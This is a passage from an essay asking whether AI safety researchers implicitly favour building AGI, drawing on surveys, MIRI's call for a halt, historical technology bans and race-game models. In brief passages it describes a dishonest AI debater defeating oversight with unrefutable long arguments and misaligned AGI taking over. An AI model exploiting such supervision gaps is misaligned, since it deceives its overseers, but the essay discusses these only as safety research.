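However, the doctor might have left out surgery because it would be harmful, or because the nearest surgeon is a thousand miles away. Someone's silence about an option can show that they rejected it without showing why. Ord, who doubted that prevention was feasible, may have wanted a moratorium but thought it unachievable.

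### Choice

Economists try to infer what people want from what they choose. If I buy tea when coffee costs the same, I probably prefer tea. If the shop has no coffee, my buying tea isn't evidence that I prefer it. The choice claim likewise requires that the chooser could realistically have done something else.

Individual researchers often couldn't switch easily from alignment to campaigning for delay. Someone with ten years of training in machine learning can contribute to alignment immediately, but might be a poor lobbyist. A large donor has far more options, because money can pay for engineers, treaty lawyers or a campaign. The claim that choosing to support alignment research means favouring AGI is therefore more plausible for funders than for researchers.

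The funding that Cremer and Kemp list is mixed, though. Open Philanthropy gave over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked, but it also gave $55 million to establish the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies policy. These grants show that the foundation was willing to pay for policy work, but not that it would have paid for a campaign against AGI.

### Reactors and needles

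Reactor safety is a good test of the four claims because people with opposite views on nuclear power study it. Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023, but it still funds reactor safety research, partly because an accident at a neighbour's reactor could affect it. Germany can fund this research without wanting reactors of its own, because the research presupposes only that reactors exist somewhere.

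In the United States, nuclear safety research was once much more closely tied to promotion. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It commissioned a large study of accident risks, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. The study's published summary compared the danger from reactors with that from meteorites. In 1979 the commission's successor withdrew its endorsement of the summary after reviewers criticised it. Critics had good reason to suspect advocacy because of the sponsor's mission and the way it presented the results, but those reasons would not apply to every engineer who studied cooling pipes.

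Needle exchanges give clean syringes to people who inject drugs, so that they don't catch HIV or hepatitis from shared ones. Opponents have long argued that handing out syringes condones drug use, and in 1988 the US Congress barred federal money from paying for exchanges. This is a version of the endorsement claim, and it fails for the same reason. Someone who wants people to stop injecting can still sensibly advise them to use clean needles if they do inject. Many exchanges also encourage people to stop by referring them to treatment.

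Both comparisons are too favourable to alignment research in one respect. Reactors and heroin were already in use when people started making them safer, but AGI does not yet exist, so people can still refuse to create it. People who inject drugs also bear much of the risk themselves, while AGI would endanger everyone.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering resembles AGI more closely on both counts. The usual proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere so that the Earth absorbs less sunlight and cools. Nobody has done this at scale, and everyone would live with the consequences. The spraying would not remove carbon dioxide, so if it stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return quickly.

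In *Solar geoengineering* (2022), the political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues called for an international non-use agreement. Governments that joined would promise to:

- stop their funding agencies from supporting development of the technology,
- ban outdoor experiments,
- refuse patents,
- not deploy the technology, even if somebody else developed it,
- oppose making it a policy option in international institutions.

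Biermann and colleagues argue that nobody can fully know the risks in advance, that hopes for a technical fix weaken the commitment to cutting emissions, and that no existing international body could control the technology fairly. They object to its "normalization", meaning that it is gradually becoming an ordinary part of climate policy discussions.

Normalisation is a claim about the effects of research, so it differs from all four claims about implicit advocacy. Even if every geoengineering researcher opposed deployment, their papers could make it more likely by making it look respectable. A researcher who secretly wanted deployment could also prevent it by publishing sufficiently discouraging results. Critics of alignment research can likewise ask how it affects the pace of AI development without settling what alignment researchers want.

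Dozens of scientists who supported geoengineering research replied in an open letter in February 2023. They wrote that their support for research was not support for use, because the uncertainties were still too large. They wanted governments to have good evidence when deciding whether to use the technology, including evidence that might count against it. Claudia Wieners and colleagues added, in *Solar radiation modification is risky, but so is rejecting it* (2023), that rejecting the technology without studying it would also be risky.

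There is a little experimental evidence on whether learning about geoengineering makes people less concerned about cutting emissions. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Christine Merk and colleagues gave some of more than 650 participants information about aerosol injection, then let all of them contribute money to reducing emissions. Those who had read the information contributed more. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, but the participants were individuals spending small sums, and a government looking for an excuse to miss its climate targets might react differently.

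The dispute is useful for judging AI safety research in two ways. First, Biermann and colleagues would let ordinary climate science continue and restrict the work that brings deployment closer. This distinction is also a sensible test of intentions, since patenting a spraying nozzle reveals more about them than modelling what the spray would do to the monsoon. Second, the letter's signatories stated their position in one sentence. Ord's policy appendix contains no comparable sentence about slowing AI, such as a recommendation to slow down if possible and do alignment research in case that fails.

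### Innocent reasons for saying nothing

One innocent reason to work on safety rather than on slowing AI is division of labour. Tsimerman is setting up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute although, as Gowers reports, he readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term. He thinks the problem needs everyone's help, and he can help as a mathematician. Gowers was less worried than Tsimerman, because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, but he still joined the institute's advisory panel. So someone can support safety research without having decided whether AI is a serious extinction risk, let alone whether AGI should exist.

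Division of labour is a good excuse only if somebody is doing the other jobs. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with people in the field, lists the mistakes they most often attributed to the AI safety movement. These included historically ignoring policy as a route to safety, and encouraging a race by supporting the leading AGI companies. The interviewees were criticising their own movement, and they partly agreed with Cremer and Kemp about what it had neglected. But the list also includes advocating an unhelpful pause, so some of them thought the movement had already asked for too much. The interviewer did not try to get a representative sample, and spoke to nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff would probably have defended a pause.

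Doubt about feasibility is another innocent reason, and some writers state it openly. Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?* considers a blanket ban on research that could lead to AGI. It objects that almost any improvement to today's AI might bring AGI closer, and that nobody knows which modification would cross the threshold. A ban would therefore have to cover nearly every project in the field, which seems extremely unlikely to happen, so the essay recommends something else. Readers can disagree with this reasoning because the essay states it, but they can't tell from a bare list of research topics whether its author reasoned the same way.

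Researchers may also keep quiet about politics because they know little about it. A computer scientist who has never studied treaties might reasonably leave them to others. This explanation fits a technical researcher much better than it fits Ord, who was used to advising governments on policy.

### The institute that changed its mind

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For most of its history it worked on what he called friendly AI, meaning superintelligence whose goals are good for people. MIRI wanted superintelligence in its early years, so applying the choice claim to it then would have led to the correct conclusion.

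In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that it would now put policy and communications first and try to get governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, because alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. He thought the release of ChatGPT had made such an agreement easier to discuss. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position at length in *The Problem*. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", and they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it.

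The phrase about current methods matters because MIRI has not given up on superintelligence forever. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says that aligning superintelligence is not impossible in principle, and he expects that people could work it out with unlimited time and retries. He fears that a method that worked on weaker systems will fail on the first one smarter than us, and that nobody will survive to correct it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's researchers write that governments could lift a halt once humanity has justified confidence that developing advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. They suggest that the world might then develop it slowly, in a single international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The word "premature" in the title of MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent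 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also suggests that MIRI objects only to creating it too early.

MIRI still seems to want much the same distant future as it did in 2000, but it now recommends nearly the opposite policy. It changed its recommendation mainly because it revised its estimate of how fast alignment research would progress and, to a lesser extent, of what governments might agree to. This fits poorly with Cremer and Kemp's view that the field's advice stems from techno-utopian values, because some of the people with the clearest techno-utopian history became the loudest advocates of a halt.

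MIRI's proposals also support the critics' suspicion that even the cautious parts of the field take an advanced technological future for granted, because they look forward to one. Someone who thinks superintelligence should never exist could campaign alongside MIRI for a halt for years, and would disagree with it only when the time came to discuss lifting the halt.

### Geoffrey Irving

MIRI had largely turned away from alignment research by the time it called for a halt, so we can't infer from its position whether people who still do the research want AGI soon. Geoffrey Irving is a better test. He worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. In *Why I joined AISI*, he says he moved to government partly because coordination is important and short of resources. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit for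 research on aligning superintelligence that hopes to raise an initial $100–150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay published by TIME in October, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He uses the number to express that several basic questions about AI remain open, and doesn't claim that it is precise. He expects these questions to stay open until it is too late to change course. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and that AI development should be paused now.

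Irving had said much the same in June, when Tom Reed interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Asked when it would be right to slow down, Irving answered "Now", and added that a careful analysis would probably put the right time in the past. He was less sure that any one developer should slow down alone, but he thought one could list fewer than ten people whose agreement would be enough.

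Irving's research could also strengthen the case for a pause. One way to supervise a system smarter than its overseers is to have two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that the honest side wins. While Irving was at OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested this with human debaters arguing about physics problems. She fixed several flaws in the procedure but couldn't fix one. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater knew it was wrong somewhere but couldn't say where, which left the judge with a plausible argument and no rebuttal. Irving says there is still no good solution.

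A finding like this is useful to someone who wants to build superintelligence safely, and just as useful to someone who wants to persuade a government that nobody yet knows how to do so. Resolution's founders plan for both uses. They hope to succeed, but they also intend to look for obstacles that show alignment is difficult, and they chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because "We might need to yell".

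But the founders also write that in an ideal world, people would find an approach to building superintelligence together with a proof that it was safe, "and then build it". So Irving and his colleagues apparently want superintelligence eventually, on strict conditions. This supports Cremer and Kemp's suspicion if the choice claim means wanting AGI at some point, but the claim is badly wrong about them if it means wanting AGI soon.

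A sceptic might answer that calling for a pause is easy. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and says the company has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He still works there. His job is better evidence of what he is willing to take part in than his words are, but it doesn't show that he wants the company to build superintelligence. He may think the company will build it with or without him, and more safely with him. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a poll of members of a rationalist forum, respondents tended to prefer a global pause, now or soon, and also to think it acceptable to work on safety at an AI company.

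### What researchers say in surveys

Irving and Tsimerman might be unusual. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the most direct evidence about the field, a survey of about 125 alignment researchers. Roughly two-thirds agreed, on a five-point scale, with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Respondents also generally thought that alignment research was not on track to solve the problem before AGI arrives, which would be a good reason to want more time.

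The sample has weaknesses. Berg and colleagues found nearly all respondents by posting a form on LessWrong, a forum where worry about AI is common, and offered a $40 donation to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. Senior researchers at AI companies may have been too busy to answer, and may be less supportive of a pause. But the respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. The sample would have to be very skewed for support among alignment researchers to have been rare.

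A dramatic slowdown and a pause are also different policies, and the statement doesn't specify who would impose either one or whether other countries would have to join. It might draw agreement from people who would accept a pause only under a worldwide treaty as well as people who want their own government to act immediately.

Most AI researchers do not work on safety, so surveys of the whole field are less relevant, but one is still useful here. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. If those who want faster progress and those who want slower progress both support more safety research, then a person's support for it is weak evidence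 of which they prefer.

Opinion in this wider group may have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support work on ways to slow AI research deliberately. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also thinks safety requires the ability to hold back AI development.

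All of this evidence is later than Cremer and Kemp's paper. By 2024, the release of ChatGPT and a widely publicised open letter had made a pause a common topic, and some of the researchers who supported one may have rejected the idea in 2021 or never thought about it. So Berg and colleagues' result makes it hard to say that alignment researchers today want AGI as fast as possible, but it doesn't show whether their predecessors did. It also doesn't show whether today's researchers want AGI eventually, because a respondent who "currently" supports a pause may, like Irving, hope that somebody will one day build superintelligence.

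## Would AGI be built whatever safety researchers recommend?

The only reason Ord gave for not recommending a moratorium on AGI was that preventing a technology may be too difficult. If he was right, that reason is enough to explain his advice, because people would recommend preparing for AGI whether they feared or wanted it. Cremer and Kemp think the field accepted this premise on too little evidence.

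### What "inevitable" could mean

People who call AGI inevitable may mean several things, some much easier to refute than others. The strictest version is technological determinism, the view that political choice hardly matters. Cremer and Kemp point out that scholars of science and technology largely dismiss it. A few valuable technologies that people could have developed but didn't are enough to refute it.

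Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) proposes a weaker claim, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom argues that general progress keeps making neglected projects easier, until even a tiny effort succeeds. He doesn't think history had to go as it did, and allows that the Industrial Revolution might never have happened. He adds that people may obtain a capability and not use it.

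The conjecture gives no date, so it allows for a very long wait for AGI. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, illustrates it with Leonardo da Vinci's flying airscrew, which came centuries before the helicopter, and with a calculating machine Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s and engineers mostly completed in 1991. A delay that long would satisfy almost everyone now calling for a pause.

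The conjecture also can't show that a permanent ban would fail. Bostrom gives two ways it could be false. Some capability might be too difficult ever to reach, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research continues elsewhere. A permanent ban on AGI would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture against a ban is already assuming that the ban would fail.

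Sandberg thinks the conjecture is a good reason to coordinate to stop it from coming true, rather than give up, since some possible technologies might end the world. But he explains why coordination gets harder as more people acquire the means to build them. Suppose several well-meaning groups decide independently whether to build something harmful, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With five groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 5%. With a hundred, it is about 63%. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist curse.

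Others who call AGI inevitable think that economic and military competition will select for it. Cremer and Kemp reply with examples from history. People used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before finding practical uses for them. Early in the Industrial Revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines, but factory owners switched to steam because it let them set up in cities full of desperate workers. The ceremonial uses suggest that people can overlook an advantage for a long time. The switch to steam is a poor counterexample because the owners wanted profit, so competition still selected the technology, though not for its reliability or efficiency.

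The most modest claim is that people could stop AGI, but trying would be a poor use of effort. Whether that is true depends on how hard the alternatives are. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that safety researchers applied a double standard. They would spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good, godlike AI, but dismiss persuading people not to build a dangerous one as too ambitious. Grace also suspected a habit of treating any force above zero as unlimited, so that a regulation looked worthless if it wouldn't catch every project. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI down, but thought the first guess should be "probably". It seems fair to apply the complaint to Ord's appendix, which recommends research of unknown difficulty but omits a moratorium because it would be difficult.

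### Technologies people held back

Cremer and Kemp's main example of successful restraint is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply lines. In 1976, the United Nations adopted a convention against hostile environmental modification, and Cremer and Kemp say the convention seems to have curtailed further research. But Sandberg notes that cloud seeding was limited and unreliable, and that nobody has achieved militarily useful weather modification since. Governments gave up something that barely worked, so this case is weak evidence that they would give up AGI.

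Blinding laser weapons were more tempting, and their production seemed imminent when countries agreed to ban them in 1995. The Red Cross said this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that a weapon of military interest had been banned before its use in battle. But armies had many other ways to disable an enemy, and they have since developed lasers that dazzle people without permanently blinding them.

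Grace looked for harder cases, where people slowed a technology of great economic value because of safety or ethics. Her list includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, which killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also barely pursued genetic modification of people, although they never explicitly agreed to hold back and Grace thinks it would make them more competitive. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison.

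These examples refute strict determinism. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because a technology can be very valuable to humanity without offering much to the people who would have to build it. A strep vaccine would have saved millions of lives but would not have given any company or army a decisive lead over its rivals. Genetically modified children would take decades to repay a government's investment. Countries that rejected nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead.

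Genetic engineering in the 1970s is a better test. In 1974, biologists who had just learned to combine DNA from different species called for a moratorium on some of the experiments. They met at Asilomar in California the next year and agreed on guidelines under which most of the work could resume. The researchers stopped despite a strong incentive to continue, since the scientific rewards were large and an industry followed. But the moratorium lasted only months and involved a small community of scientists who largely depended on public money, so it is better evidence that a short pause is possible than that a long halt is.

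The incentive was strongest for nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Sandberg says governments failed to keep the basic secrets but could restrict materials and components, and that political pressure did more than law. Their success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons is impressive, but it came after the first countries had built them. If the first superintelligence could kill everyone, limiting the number of later ones would not help.

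| Technology | Incentive to build | What restraint achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile weather modification | Weak, because it barely worked | The ban has held |
| Human reproductive cloning | Weak, because few people want it | Bans in most countries have held |
| Blinding lasers | Moderate | The ban has largely held, with partial workarounds |
| Genetic engineering | Strong | A short moratorium, then guidelines |
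| Nuclear weapons | Very strong | Fewer owners, but no prevention |
| Strong encryption | Strong | US export controls in the 1990s largely failed |
| Recreational drugs | Strong | Production and use remain widespread |

Sandberg concludes from cases like these that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces the rules. He finds that bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved.

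By the criteria on this list, the prospects for a ban on AGI are mixed. Training the strongest models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but demand for AGI is enormous. The number of parties is somewhere in between, since few companies are at the frontier, and Irving thought that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough to slow development. The advantage of visible data centres may not last. Better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers do the same training in much smaller ones, so a ban would be easier to enforce today than in twenty years.

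Sandberg also warns that no ban has been completely effective. But researchers and businesses respond to bans more than criminals do, because they want funding, prestige and legal certainty. An illegal AGI project would lack most of the money and staff that the field now attracts. Grace's example of penicillin shows that a valuable technology can be delayed for years when few people work on it. Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould affected bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

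### The comparison with biology

Cremer and Kemp's footnote about biology gives some reason to doubt that the field's pessimism about stopping AI is sincere. They have seen no convincing argument that stopping dangerous biological research is more feasible than stopping AI. They suggest that the field may be more willing to stop the biological research because of "desire, not tractability", since AI is central to the techno-utopian future and experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not.

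Those experiments are called gain-of-function research, and scientists do them partly to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic. In 2011, two teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily suspended such work for about a year. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and lifted the pause in December 2017 after setting up a review procedure.

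Mirror bacteria are a more extreme case. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them, and they could spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create them unless compelling new evidence showed they were safe. They thought creating them would take at least a decade. Some of the scientists had previously been working towards mirror life.

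Both kinds of research are easier to stop than AGI in some ways. Few laboratories do them, and most of those depend on public or charitable funders, who can end a project by refusing to pay for it. No large industry is waiting for the results. Scientists can also give up mirror bacteria and still study individual mirror molecules, which might make useful drugs. Biological research is harder to stop in another way, because a small team can alter a virus in an ordinary-looking laboratory, while nobody can train a frontier AI model in one.

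The footnote also treats desire and feasibility as rival explanations, but how feasible it is to ban a technology depends heavily on how much people want it. Even a safety researcher who loathed AGI would find it harder to ban than mirror bacteria, because so many companies and governments want AGI. Cremer and Kemp would have to show that the explanation is the researchers' own desire for AGI.

Nuclear weapons can distinguish the two explanations, because many governments want them but they have no place in a techno-utopian future. If desire explained Ord's advice, he should have been willing to recommend abolishing them. His recommendations on nuclear war include renewing arms-control treaties and taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, but not abolition. This suggests that he does adjust his advice to what he thinks governments will accept.

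Sandberg, who worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, is another counterexample. His main advice on gain-of-function research, to speed up universal vaccines and build deliberate weak points into the viruses, closely resembles his advice on AI. But his discussion of AI also shows how hard it can be to separate desire from feasibility. He considers safety techniques the most plausible solution "given the immense desirability of AI", which he says could multiply human capital indefinitely and give us powerful new ways of thinking. He may be predicting what other people will want, expressing what he wants, or doing both.

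Cremer and Kemp's comparison is stronger as a complaint about timing. Scientists opposed mirror bacteria before anyone had built an industry on them. AGI was at a similar stage in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy argued for giving up certain dangerous technologies, including intelligent robots. That year Yudkowsky founded an institute to build superintelligence. Few people tried to stop AGI at that stage, which is partly why stopping it is harder now.

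### The race argument

The usual reason for thinking that nobody will stop now is that rivals would overtake them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the argument before criticising it. It rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination.
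3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing to AGI or probably will.

If all four are true, two rival countries seem to face a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with invented payoffs, then revise them in two steps. The table gives country A's payoffs.

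| What happens | Racers' view | After counting more risks | After doubting the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On the racers' view, A should race whatever its rival does, because racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

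The first revision lowers the payoff when both race, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Misaligned AGI might take over, or people might use aligned AGI to seize power. A country that feared losing the race might start a war, rapid disruption might break down society, or people might gradually hand control to AI. Alignment research directly addresses only the first of these. Racing could also undermine nuclear deterrence. If AI could locate a country's missile submarines, that country could no longer count on retaliating and might be quicker to launch in a crisis.

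The second revision lowers the payoff for racing alone, because winning may not bring world domination. A small lead in AI might not be enough to dominate, and a large one would be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' defences against hackers at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only level 5 would stop the best-equipped states from stealing a model. Rivals could also sabotage or bomb a data centre.

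Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on their final numbers it is still never the worse choice. If the rival holds back, A gets 3 whether or not it races, and if the rival races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government that was unsure about its rival would still have a reason to race, unless racing alone gave it less than 3, for instance because other countries could detect it and impose sanctions. Their case therefore depends heavily on their claim that verification and enforcement are possible. They ask readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, and note that extinction may be far worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen their case.

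Grace offers a simple model in which the size of the risk decides whether there is a race at all. Building AI costs 1, a lone builder who survives takes 10 from the other side, and if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs both sides 10. The expected payoff of building alone is:

−1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 9 − 20*p*

This is better than nothing only if *p* is below 45%, in which case each side should build regardless of what the other does. Between 45% and 90%, each side does best by copying the other, so they can avoid a race if they trust each other to hold back. Above 90%, neither side should build, even if the other does.

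These thresholds are high because, in the model, extinction is no worse than losing the race. If the loss from extinction is 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold falls to about 8%. Grace says the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, which is around that threshold. Grace stresses that the payoffs are made up, but they show how governments with slightly different estimates of the risk could disagree about whether to race.

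A more complicated model of Grace's supports Ord's advice. One side races and ignores safety, while the other decides how to divide its effort between safety and speed. Half of the second side's safety work also helps the racer. On one plausible-looking set of numbers, with only a 7% chance that unaligned AGI causes doom, the second side should put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because making the likely winner much safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. So if a reckless developer is bound to build AGI, publishing alignment research may be a good response, provided the developer uses it.

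Governments may race to build AGI even if doing so is a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that countries were not yet in an AGI race, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved between countries. But companies were already competing, and that may be enough to get AGI built. They also warn that talk of a race between countries can be self-fulfilling, because a country that starts racing gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Safety researchers who tell ministers that AGI is coming regardless may make its development slightly more likely.

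If AGI is unstoppable, much of safety research is also less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use Joe Carlsmith's idea of capability restraint, the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Testing can reveal that the next model would be too dangerous to build, but that helps only if somebody can then stop. A researcher who recommends dangerous-capability tests is therefore assuming that developers can stop, at least for a while. Many methods for supervising AI work only up to a certain level of capability, so they also depend on this ability to hold development back.

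### Getting the order right

Someone who still thinks AGI is coming can try to influence what comes before it. This is the aim of differential technological development, which in Sandberg's account works roughly as follows:

1. Identify a technology that could do serious harm.
2. Look for another technology that would reduce the harm. It might make the dangerous technology itself safer, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons, protect people from its effects, as airbags do in cars, or replace it, as solar power can replace coal.
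3. Estimate which will arrive first if nobody intervenes.
4. If the dangerous one will, speed up the protective one, slow down the dangerous one, or do both.

Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. A powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so cryptographers are already developing codes that it could not break. Organisations can adopt these codes before anyone builds such a computer.

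If alignment needed thirty more years of research at the current pace and AGI were ten years away, then even at double the pace the research would finish five years after AGI arrived. Delaying AGI by five years as well would give researchers enough time to finish.

Cremer and Kemp object that a simple ban would be easier. They are right about slowing technologies down, which also requires much more judgement about which projects to slow than a ban does. But their objection doesn't apply to speeding up a protective technology, because one willing funder can do that even if a hundred others mistakenly refuse. The strategy also doesn't need precise control, because only the order in which technologies arrive has to be right. The objection is therefore strongest against using the whole strategy as a substitute for a ban.

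Their other worry, that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be dangerous, has good historical support. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Soviet censors saw no military use for the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be unusually destructive long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. AGI may be similar, since people fear it for the general capability that defines it.

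It is less clear whether alignment research can serve as a protective technology. Sandberg, drawing on earlier work, says technological fixes tend to succeed when they act directly on the problem, when people can agree on whether they worked, and when they improve on something that already exists. The new encryption does well on all three. Alignment would act directly on the problem, but researchers have no agreed way to confirm that a system more capable than they are is aligned, and they don't know whether today's methods can be improved enough to work on such a system. Persistent funding can improve a technology, as it did with solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, but that took decades. Sandberg still mainly emphasises speeding up protective technology. If alignment is as uncertain as this suggests, supporters of his strategy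 should care at least as much about slowing AGI down.

### Making society more resilient

People can also prepare for dangerous AI without changing the AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. Society therefore needs defences that work even when some models are misaligned or in the wrong hands.

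*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) proposes such an agenda for US critical infrastructure. It warns that AI is becoming part of that infrastructure's core functions faster than anyone can guard against the risks. For example, a power company that could still run its grid by hand would be less vulnerable if its AI failed, whether because of a bug, a hacker or a misaligned model.

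Cremer and Kemp would probably welcome this shift. They complain that the field concentrates on hazards, such as AGI itself, and neglects how exposed and vulnerable people are to them. They blame determinism, suggesting that reducing exposure to a technology may seem pointless if it is bound to arrive. But people usually have more reason to prepare for a hazard they can't prevent, which is why engineers strengthen buildings against earthquakes. A likelier explanation is that many researchers fear no preparation would protect people from a superintelligence.

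Kapoor and colleagues also criticise technological determinism, but they use the term for a different belief, that superintelligence will overcome every social and institutional obstacle to its effects. They say that many AI chief executives believe this, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI down. Someone can hold this belief without thinking that superintelligence will inevitably be built. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, thinks governments can stop superintelligence from being built, but that no institution could withstand it once somebody built it.

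Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. AI might discover drugs much faster, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found better ways to run them. They developed this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is something like a separate species.

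How far resilience can replace restraint depends on whether they are right about this. Backup systems and better cybersecurity would help against criminals, accidents and careless reliance on AI, but much less against a system that could outthink their designers. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The team sees a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If the gap closed quickly, society would have much less time to adapt, and resilience would work best alongside a slowdown.

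A country can start building resilience without waiting for its rivals, which is an advantage over a ban. Anyone who sincerely believes that AGI is unstoppable should therefore recommend resilience alongside alignment research. Ord's 2020 appendix has no clear example of a resilience measure for AI, but the report he helped write for the British government a year later has several, including stress-testing government AI systems and keeping AI out of nuclear command. The later advice is closer to what we would expect from someone who thought AGI was coming and wanted people to survive it.

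## Is never building AGI itself a loss?

Cremer and Kemp's other explanation for the field's advice is that researchers want advanced AI, at least as a means to something else. Some of the evidence is in how the field defines existential risk. Under its most influential definitions, humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe by never developing its technology far enough, even if nobody died.

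### Catastrophe without extinction

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". One of his four kinds of disaster is the "crunch", in which people survive but neither they nor their descendants ever gain abilities far beyond ours. A religious or ecological movement could cause a crunch by taking over the world and permanently ending technological progress, or the necessary technology might be too hard to develop. He accepted that, by this definition, a species that never developed a technological civilisation would have suffered an existential disaster.

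In the 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom renamed this kind of disaster "permanent stagnation". Humanity stagnates permanently if it survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning near-maximal productivity and control over nature.

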